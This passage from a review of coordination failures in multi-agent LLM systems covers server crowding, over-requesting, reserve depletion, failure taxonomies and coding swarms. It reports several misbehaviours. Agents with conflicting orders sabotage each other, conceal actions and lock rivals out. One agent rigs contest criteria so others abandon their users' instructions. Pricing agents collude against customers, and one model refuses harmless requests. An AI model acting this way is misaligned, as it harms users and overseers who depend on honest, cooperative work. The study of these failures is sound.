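A second experiment removed the swings and tested a single decision. Nine agents had one round left. The status report still listed server A as down, but a separate record showed that it had just completed a job. The two servers could complete eight of the nine jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The agents could not see each other's choices.

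Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to server A, so server B stood idle and they completed only about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. No model reached 7.4 jobs, the average expected if each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%.

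Each agent had used the evidence sensibly, since A was available. To test whether the agents' similarity caused the loss, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompts without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across all groups, both arrangements used the same set of prompts.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
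|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The figures are average numbers of completed jobs. Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in the last two columns, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so the difference in output came from how the choices were distributed within each group. This is strong evidence that similarity itself can waste capacity, even if no individual choice gets worse.

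In 1990, Hogg and Huberman had proposed variety as a remedy for oscillation. Giving agents different numbers supplied that variety, but it didn't work for every model. Haiku's agents ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, and Luna's agents hardly responded to them. In a related test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A raised the average to 7.46 for Sol and Haiku. Telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were competing had no effect.

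Crowding also does no harm if there is room or time for everyone. Haiku's agents still all chose A when only six jobs remained, or when they had a second round, and lost nothing. A monitor that flagged every agreement among agents would therefore raise false alarms.

The same team had earlier simulated commuters in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty copies of a GPT model, each given its own past travel times, chose between two identical roads. In one round, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 of the 50 ended up on the same road. Numerical traffic reports reduced these swings.

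A shared tip about the roads and a warning that other drivers might follow it led to a different failure, in which most agents settled on one road and stayed there. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes but would have needed only 26 if it alone had switched. Agents rarely switched, and none of the ten groups had recovered by round 100. Delayed information can't explain the crowding, which persisted long after the information was up to date.

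### Overcrowding at a bar with two places

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that repeatedly choose whether to use a resource of limited capacity. In every round, each agent decides whether to go to a bar or stay at home. An agent chooses correctly if it goes when the bar has room for everyone who turns up, or stays at home when it doesn't. The agents know the capacity, the number of players and the attendance in recent rounds, but they can't communicate.

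Mori and Johnson compared the language models with players who go to the bar at random, each with a probability equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of players. With four players and two places, that probability is 50%. The bar is too full when three or four players go, which happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, or 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the bar in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

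Mori and Johnson suspect that the agents reason alike. If *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the attendance is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Four agents that always make the same choice therefore have four times the variance of four independent ones. But similarity doesn't fully explain the 72.5% overload rate, because four identical agents that went half the time would overload the bar in 50% of rounds. Each overload requires at least three agents, so average attendance must have been at least 2.2, which means the larger models were also going too often.

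The prompts contributed to this. Agents had personalities, and some prompts told them to expect an uncrowded bar. With three agents and one place, groups of optimists overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds, and groups of cautious agents did so in 25%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings also differed between the runs with large and small models, so the experiment doesn't establish that more capable models coordinate worse. Several of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old.

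Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more varied examples of agents making similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title although nobody had suggested a subject. When agents were free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself.

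Factory programs can behave alike too. The shuttles in the simulated Valenciennes cell all chose the same station whenever a place opened, and they blocked the conveyor. But an engineer had written their rule and could have predicted this from it. Nobody wrote a rule for how copies of a model should name a branch, so a designer can't list in advance all the cases in which the copies will make the same choice. Anthropic's examples don't show how often this happens, and they include no human comparison group.

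### When it pays to ask for too much

Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so how much capacity was lost is unclear.

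Competition could produce this failure even among quite different agents, although Anthropic attributes it to similarity. If a place goes to whoever asks first after it becomes free, an agent improves its chances by asking often, and every agent has a reason to ask faster than the others. The contract net has no such race, because a machine gains nothing by sending the same bid twice and a physical part can stand in only one queue. Software requests take almost no effort to repeat, so this cause is largely new.

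An experiment with a shared server shows more precisely how a rule can reward excess. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents request computing power from a server with a capacity of 20 units. Each could ask for 2 to 8 units per round. If the total *X* was above 20, an agent that asked for *x* units received

*x* · (20/*X*)²

If all the agents ask for 4, each gets 4, but if they all ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 2. The agents had reports on past allocations and reductions, but they still asked for too much. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, which put the agent's own task first, put the server's limit first, or gave no order of priority. The last two reduced the losses, but none eliminated them.

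The formula encourages this. Suppose four agents ask for 4 units each. If the fifth asks for 8 instead of 4, the total requested becomes 24, and the fifth agent receives 5.6 units while the others drop to 2.8 each. An agent's share keeps rising with its request until it asks for as much as all the others combined. No agent may ask for more than 8, and the other four always ask for at least 8 in total, so a larger request always brings a larger share in that round.

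Each agent therefore benefited from its own choices, at least in the short run. Neither better load forecasts nor a more varied group of agents would have removed this incentive. A limit of 4 units per agent would have prevented the overload, as would a rule that reduced only the largest requests.

Huang and colleagues also built a miniature warehouse, in which a picker fetches items and a faster packer ships them. Agents earned points for each completed operation and lost points for idle time. The packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none with the older GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues count any such switch as a failure of role stability, but help from an idle packer might be useful in a flexible factory. The count alone doesn't show whether the switches reduced output.

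### Draining a shared energy reserve

Taking too much is more damaging when the resource has to renew itself. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent had a surplus by day but needed more than that surplus at night. It could keep the surplus in its own battery or add it to the reserve, and at night it could switch off some equipment or draw on the reserve. After using their own surplus, the four agents together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round.

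The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and grew every day by

*rS*(1 − *S*/60)

where *S* is the energy in it and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full. Below that level, a smaller reserve also grows more slowly, so a shortage makes itself worse. Heavy use could also reduce the reserve's capacity in later rounds.

The researchers changed only *r*, which determines the fastest possible growth. The table shows how far the reserve was below half its current capacity, averaged over the 24 rounds. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

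| Fastest growth, kWh per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents kept the reserve healthy as long as its growth could cover their demand. When it couldn't, they drew the reserve down, and in the last condition they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. On average it lasted until round 14 to 20, depending on the model. It would have been empty in about the tenth round if the agents had taken 11 kWh every round and returned nothing, so they must have held back or contributed something, but not enough to sustain the reserve.

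The language models could have avoided this by following a simple policy, calculated by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, that kept the reserve healthy in every condition. The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it when energy was scarce if they valued each round at 90%. The language models' results resembled those of the less patient users.

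This looks like short-sighted bidding, which neglects both the future and other units. The agents protected their current supply, and almost all of the shortages came in the second half of the run. But the experiment can't show that they valued the future less. They may have misjudged how the reserve grows, or failed to coordinate even though each wanted to save it. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two.

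Overdrawing a reserve leaves less for every later round, whereas in most factories a machine assigned the wrong job today will usually have the same capacity tomorrow. The experiment also doesn't show whether similarity between agents made the outcomes worse, because every group consisted of copies of one model. All three models were modest versions or earlier releases, not the strongest available by late 2026.

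Other experiments suggest that agents' short-sightedness depends heavily on their instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and both bid 0.5, each gets half of it and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

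When prompted to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the higher bids. When prompted to maximize their gains over ten rounds and told that lower bids would help everyone, they lowered their bids together. When they were not told how long the game would last, their behavior was unstable. The prompt that led to lower bids contained most of the answer, and with more than two agents the method worked only if they could see each other's bids. The agents around the energy reserve were given no such hint and could not see each other's choices.

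Operators also don't always want agents to cooperate. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight competing sellers, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices through a public list. They avoided a price war, but at their customers' expense.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model instructions that they could not all carry out. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a computer they could all access, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

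With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference. They obstructed each other's work while protecting their own, and some concealed what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out. In other runs, all but one gave up, or the agents recognized that they had conflicting orders and agreed on a truce. After a truce, they often undid the damage, left apologies and asked for a person to decide.

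Outcomes varied greatly between models. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most runs settled within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos runs, though, one agent shut the others out before later restoring their access. On a system in daily use, that interruption could have done harm before the truce.

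A truce also doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

The closest failure in a factory is the livelock of two carts in a narrow aisle. Both carts can get through if one waits, but a program can't be converted entirely to three different languages. Factory units also have much narrower powers; a machine in a contract net can submit a better bid, but it has no command for disabling its competitors. The factory cases therefore lack the main causes here, which are incompatible orders and broad access to a shared computer.

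The agents' similarity may have added to the conflict, since each copy was likely to interpret the others' actions in the same hostile way. Anthropic reports results only for groups of identical models, so this effect can't be separated from the effect of the orders. Even a perfectly cooperative group could not have carried out all three orders. Someone with authority over the program had to choose a language, but the agents started work before anyone had done so.

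## Failures seen in traces and field reports of AI agent systems

To learn how often agents deadlock or crowd onto one server in ordinary work, researchers read traces, which are logs of what each agent wrote and did during a run. Experiments can show only that these failures happen when a researcher sets up the conditions for them. Companies that run large groups of coding agents have also described what went wrong and what they changed.

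### Fourteen types of failure

Several later studies use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, a list of 14 failure types in three groups that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. To test the definitions, three people independently labeled 15 traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labeled traces on a larger scale. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, the software packages that connect the agents. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model's labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

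The table gives each type's share of all the failures in the dataset, next to the factory failure it most resembles.

| Group | Type | Share | Closest factory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step | 15.7% | Livelock |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% | Livelock |
| | Disobeying the task description | 11.8% | None |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | None |
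| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% | None |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | None |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | None |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | None |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | None |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Myopia |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% | Myopia |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% | None |
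| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | None |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% | None |

Even with this generous matching, only about 31% of the failures resemble anything in the factory literature. Most of the others depend on language or judgment. A machine's program can't misread a task announcement that has a fixed form, and it can't calculate one bid and then send another unless it has a bug. A factory can also measure a finished part, while an agent often has to judge whether a program or a report is right.

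None of the 14 types is a deadlock, a swing in load, an endlessly growing queue or nervous replanning. This may be because the agents in each system in the dataset share an orchestrator and a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). Agents that work on one task under an orchestrator have little to compete for. A trace also ends with its task, so it can't show a queue that grows over hundreds of tasks. The taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that these failures are rare in larger systems.

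The list also changes when each agent keeps its own private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* finds no equivalent of lost history, restarted conversations or repeated steps in this setting, but failing to ask for clarification becomes more acute. New types of failure also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs, or finding it only if the request is worded the right way. In Shaw's contract net, by contrast, each cell compared the task with a list of what its machines could do.

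### Newer models and group debates

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to both successful and failed runs, which shows which types are more common in failed runs. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. An agent may have good reason to repeat steps while exploring a problem, so a count of repetitions is a poor measure of livelock.

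Incorrect checking separated the two groups much better:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect checking | Successful runs with incorrect checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap is inherent, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has often passed a check that should have caught the error.

*Ask Your Advisor* studies agents that can consult a stronger model. On a benchmark of software repairs, verification failures were common in every condition. When the agents did not choose for themselves when to consult, they also often ignored the advice. PROSA's order holons may also decline a staff holon's advice, but they have a rule for when to do so.

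The largest of the newer studies, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), examines debates, mostly in groups of three, five or seven agents running on open models of various sizes. In a typical debate, the agents first answered a question independently. They then saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to four more rounds. The researchers collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

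In 60% of these, the group agreed too early, without checking. In 834 of them, or 26%, Pitre and colleagues found "oscillating consensus", in which the group keeps switching between answers or stays split. Only the switching resembles oscillation in a factory. It might have a similar cause, since all the agents revise at once in response to the previous round, but Pitre and colleagues didn't test this.

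A comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly covers the same subjects except coding:

| Problem | Correct debates | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Oscillating consensus | 14% | 29% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in the wrong and correct debates, so the difference seems to lie in whether the agents corrected them. However, the two sets of debates were labeled differently. The instructions for labeling the wrong debates assumed that a failure had occurred, while the model that labeled the correct ones was not told how they had ended. This may explain some of the gap, and Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large differences.

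They also used the same questions to compare arrangements that differed in one respect. Adding an active supervisor reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate, since a group that stops switching between answers may have settled on a wrong one. Letting agents retrieve evidence helped far more, cutting failures on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven brought no significant improvement. The majority overrode a correct minority in 18% of debates in the larger groups, compared with 11% in the smaller ones.

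Newer models have similar trouble with information that few agents hold. Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents a choice between two options. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Withheld information makes up less than 1% of the failures in the 2025 taxonomy, but it may be easy to overlook in a trace because the conversation contains no sign of a fact that nobody mentioned.

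### How far to trust the labels

Labeling a failed run is harder than the early agreement figures suggest. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software-engineering backgrounds sorted failures into four categories derived from the taxonomy. Their agreement on the main category was only 0.62 on a similar scale, and in 74% of cases all three located the failure at the same point in the run. Failed runs often contain several mistakes, and deciding which one mattered most takes some judgment.

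Language models also disagree about why runs fail. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models given a run's final response and the correct answer offered different explanations for the failure. This method is particularly unsuitable for finding livelocks, because the final response doesn't show whether the agents had been repeating steps without making progress. The percentages in trace studies are best read as rough rankings.

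### Peers, planners and locks at Cursor

Large coding projects resemble factories more than the debates do, because many agents need the same files. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran into several factory failures when it tried flat control. Wilson Lin of Cursor writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock that only one agent could hold at a time was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task.

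Agents held locks too long or never released them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and others changed the file without one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because of waiting. PROSA's expiring reservations address abandoned locks but don't prevent an agent from ignoring a lock.

Cursor then dropped the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. No agent had to wait for an absent lock owner, and the software enforced the rule. This worked better, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress. The result resembles a livelock, but the cause is closer to myopia, because each agent picked its own task and none had to take the hard ones.

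In the next design, the agents no longer had equal status. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle started fresh. Hundreds of workers could now share one project with few conflicts, and the system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

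A later version peaked at about 2,000 agents running at once, Lin told software developer Simon Willison in an interview. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that the system ran continuously for a week and produced a browser that mostly worked but was never meant for outside users.

In a still faster swarm, the coordination problems moved up to the planners. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this swarm made 1,000 changes per second, too many for the standard version-control program, so Cursor wrote its own. Two planners would sometimes design the same feature in different places without knowing about each other. Planners that did know about each other could cause worse problems, because they blocked one another with competing edits. The hierarchy had solved the coordination problem for the workers, but the planners had no common superior to settle their conflicts.

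### Sixteen agents and one bug

Locks caused less trouble in a project at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. They worked without an orchestrator for two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to the shared code. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control program rejected the second claim. Locks may have caused less trouble than at Cursor because the program enforced them or because each task had its own lock, but the projects differed in many other ways.

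The arrangement worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. Then the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and this was effectively one huge test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. The locks could not help because the work was no longer divided into separate tasks.

Carlini's remedy was to divide it again, with the help of GCC, an established compiler:

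1. A test program picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC.
2. The agents' compiler handles the rest.
3. If the kernel works, the bug is not in the files that the agents' compiler handled.
4. If it doesn't, the test program gives some of those files to GCC as well, which narrows down the location.

Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed an additional search. The random selection made near-identical agents do different things, as did the random numbers that Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents. Carlini also had each agent run its own fixed random sample of the tests. Each agent could then check whether its latest change had broken anything in its sample, and together the agents still covered all the tests.

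Neither account shows how often such problems occur. Cursor and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and they chose which projects to write about. Carlini's diagnosis is fairly convincing because the fix removed one specific cause and the agents then made progress. It is harder to tell what helped at Cursor, which tried different models, prompts and structures. Lin thought the prompts mattered more than the models or the software that ran them.

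### The same project with different models

Anthropic's report on multiagent systems provides a partial comparison. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The researchers varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions. They asked some groups in general terms to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and in others made one agent the chief executive, which assigned work to the rest.

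The choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, which made little difference. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 requests to add changes to the shared code, but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents that had made them abandoned them. The resulting backlog resembles that of an unstable shop, except that it came from incompatible changes rather than idle machines. Twelve hours is too short to show whether it would have grown without limit.

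Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents often worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so a high completion rate did not mean a good product. Naming a chief executive in a prompt is a weaker intervention than assigning fixed roles, as Cursor did, so the result doesn't rule out that Cursor's roles helped.

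### Livelock in shared workspaces

Agents that share a workspace can keep responding to each other indefinitely. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls this a reactive loop. One agent writes a finding in a shared document, a second agent reads it and adds a follow-up, and the first responds to the follow-up. Each response may be reasonable, but the operator keeps paying for an exchange that makes no progress.

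The guide distinguishes these loops from duplicate work and simultaneous edits, which developers can handle with locks, version numbers or a division of the files. For reactive loops, it recommends an explicit stopping rule, which can end the run at a time limit, after a set number of cycles without new findings, or when an agent assigned to judge the answer decides it is good enough. The second option measures progress instead of activity, as a monitor would have to do to catch the two carts in the narrow aisle. But someone has to define what counts as a new finding, because the loop can continue if a reworded version of an old one qualifies.

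A similar loop can form between an agent that writes a draft and another that checks it, if the first can't fix what the second objects to. The guide suggests limiting the number of attempts, then passing the problem to a person or returning the best draft with a warning. It recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator, but cautions that details often get lost when every message between agents passes through it. The advice draws on Anthropic's experience with developers, but the guide doesn't report how often loops occur or any tests of how well the stopping rules work.

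Shared workspaces can also make coordination too easy. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews incidents in which agents that were supposed to work independently found unauthorized ways to cooperate.

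## Tests of supervisors, arbiters and admission rules on AI agents

Cursor got far more work out of planners and workers than out of agents with equal status, but we can't tell from its account how much of this was due to the hierarchy. Several research groups have run tests that can separate such effects better, by adding a remedy to a group of agents and measuring what changes. The supervisor is another LLM agent in some of these tests, and ordinary code that blocks or delays certain actions in others.

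### Orchestrators on different kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
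- In decentralized teams, the agents debate as peers over several rounds, which is flat control.
- In centralized teams, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results before combining them.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the other agents can also send each other some messages directly.

Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each team member therefore had fewer tokens than a single agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

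| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 60 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 | 35 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| Average of all six sets | 47 | 37 | 48 | 46 | 45 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent needed three steps to make a stone wall: look up the recipe, lay out the stone and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

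Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each structure amplifies errors. With a single agent set at 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. The factors are estimates of the extra work that failed coordination causes during a run, not of how many more tasks a team fails. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralized teams the ratio is almost exactly 1.

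Agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 8% under an orchestrator and 16–25% when working alone. Coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Workers in hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also messaged each other directly, and those messages seem to have caused more confusion than they cleared up.

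Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from the whole set of results that more agents tend to help only where a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a software benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, describes it as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. A developer could use it to choose a structure for each task before a run, but not to change the structure during one. ADACOR does change structure during a run, switching between supervisor and local control.

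The rule failed in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent carried out its orders, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average, the share of cases it solved was about 28 percentage points lower. In two comparisons the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain from using a team, but the team's share was 13 and 22 points lower.

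Yang and Shi expected a team to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but found no measurable reduction. Instead, the team more often ran out of tokens or did nothing. However, its orchestrator was seriously handicapped by planning without a description of the database agent's tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. A factory supervisor with no list of what each machine can do would probably do badly too, so the result is weaker evidence against orchestrators that know their agents' tools.

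### A chief executive and an arbiter

In Anthropic's game-building swarms, the choice of model mattered far more than naming a chief executive, and the gap between models widened as the swarms grew. Between 10 and 80 agents, the share of proposed changes that reached the shared code fell steeply with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic averaged these shares over all the prompts, so they could hide a small benefit from having a chief executive.

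*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compared eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others and were explicitly told to help. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative, so developers can't count on newer models to cooperate better.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a supervisor a narrower job. A swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new, but assigned no work. Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each searching its own section of code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

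About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, both methods needed roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so an operator might want to use both. Anthropic did not run a swarm without the arbiter, so the arbiter's own contribution is unknown.

### The radio network

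When the supervisor is ordinary code, its rules can be simple enough for a proof. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) built an arbiter for a mobile radio cell that two agents adjust. The cell can send up to 51 blocks of data at a time. It serves two groups of users, each with a quota of blocks, and a cap limits the total the cell may use.

A service agent protects the first group, whose data should arrive within 18 milliseconds. An energy agent tries to keep the cell from holding more capacity than it uses. Neither has any information about the other, and together they can fall into a cycle:

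1. Delays exceed the target, so the service agent raises the first group's quota by two blocks.
2. The cell now has spare capacity. If it uses less than 72% of the cap, the energy agent lowers the cap by two blocks.
3. The lower cap leaves fewer blocks for the users, and delays rise again.

The agents act every five seconds, but a change takes about seven seconds to show up in their measurements. Each agent therefore takes further steps in the same direction before it has data on the effect of the first. If the agents also react strongly enough to each other's changes, the swings never settle, and their size is at least

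δ · ⌈τ / *T*⌉

where δ is the size of a step, τ is the delay, *T* is the time between actions, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 2 × 2, or four blocks. The cause is the same as in the Huberman–Hogg model, except that two opposed controllers take the place of many similar agents.

With the arbiter in place, the agents can only propose changes. The arbiter accepts a proposal if it meets three conditions:

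1. The quotas still fit under the cap, and the first group keeps a guaranteed minimum.
2. Nobody has changed the same quantity in the last eight seconds.
3. The change is at least one block.

If proposals conflict, restoring service takes priority over saving energy. Because eight seconds is longer than the delay, every accepted change is based on measurements that already reflect the previous change to that quantity. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prove that the changes then stop at an allocation that respects all the limits but may not be a good one.

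They tested the arbiter on real network software with a simulated radio link, using five six-minute runs per condition. The table shows how far the cap swung after the first 40 seconds and how often each group's service missed its target.

| Condition | Swing in the cap, in blocks | First group misses target | Second group misses target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, fixed quotas | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
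| Service agent only | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents and arbiter | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The arbiter nearly stopped the swings and protected the second group. But the cell with no agents did about as well on both counts and served the first group better, so in this test the arbiter mainly undid harm the agents had caused. Some of that harm did not come from the conflict, because the service agent on its own left the second group short more than half the time. The first group's figures are poor throughout because the simulated link was slow and erratic.

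The test gives little evidence about the waiting rule, the part designed to stop the cycle. The arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them because the quotas would have exceeded the cap. The cycle was also fairly weak. When the load rose for the second time, the cap moved in only three of the five runs that had no arbiter.

The first group's service did not improve because the two agents could reach a stalemate. Suppose the quotas are 26 and 18, which add up to the cap of 44. The runs with the arbiter settled near these values. The arbiter must now refuse both a larger quota and a lower cap. The service agent would need to raise the quota and the cap together, but a proposal can change only one quantity. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang plan to allow combined proposals. They also plan to test LLM agents, since both agents in this experiment followed fixed rules.

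### Waiting in line for a model

In April 2026 a group of researchers started 11 coding agents at once, all using the same account with Anthropic's model service. Three of them lost their connection and could not recover, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, report that the service had enough capacity for all 11 if they had taken turns. They wrote a program, HiveMind, that sits between the agents and the service and works as follows:

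- It limits how many requests can be in progress at once.
- It keeps track of the service's own limits and pauses requests before they reach them.
- It raises its limit by 0.5 at a time while responses are quick, and halves it after an error or a slow spell. After one error at a limit of five, it takes five good intervals to get back to five.
- It stops an agent that has used up its token budget.
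- It can serve urgent tasks first, and short ones before long ones.

HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so a failure only makes the agent wait longer. Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with a simulated service and simulated agents that gave up at the first error.

| Agents | Random errors in the service | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0% | 0% |
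| 10 | No | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | No | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | Yes | 73% | 18% |

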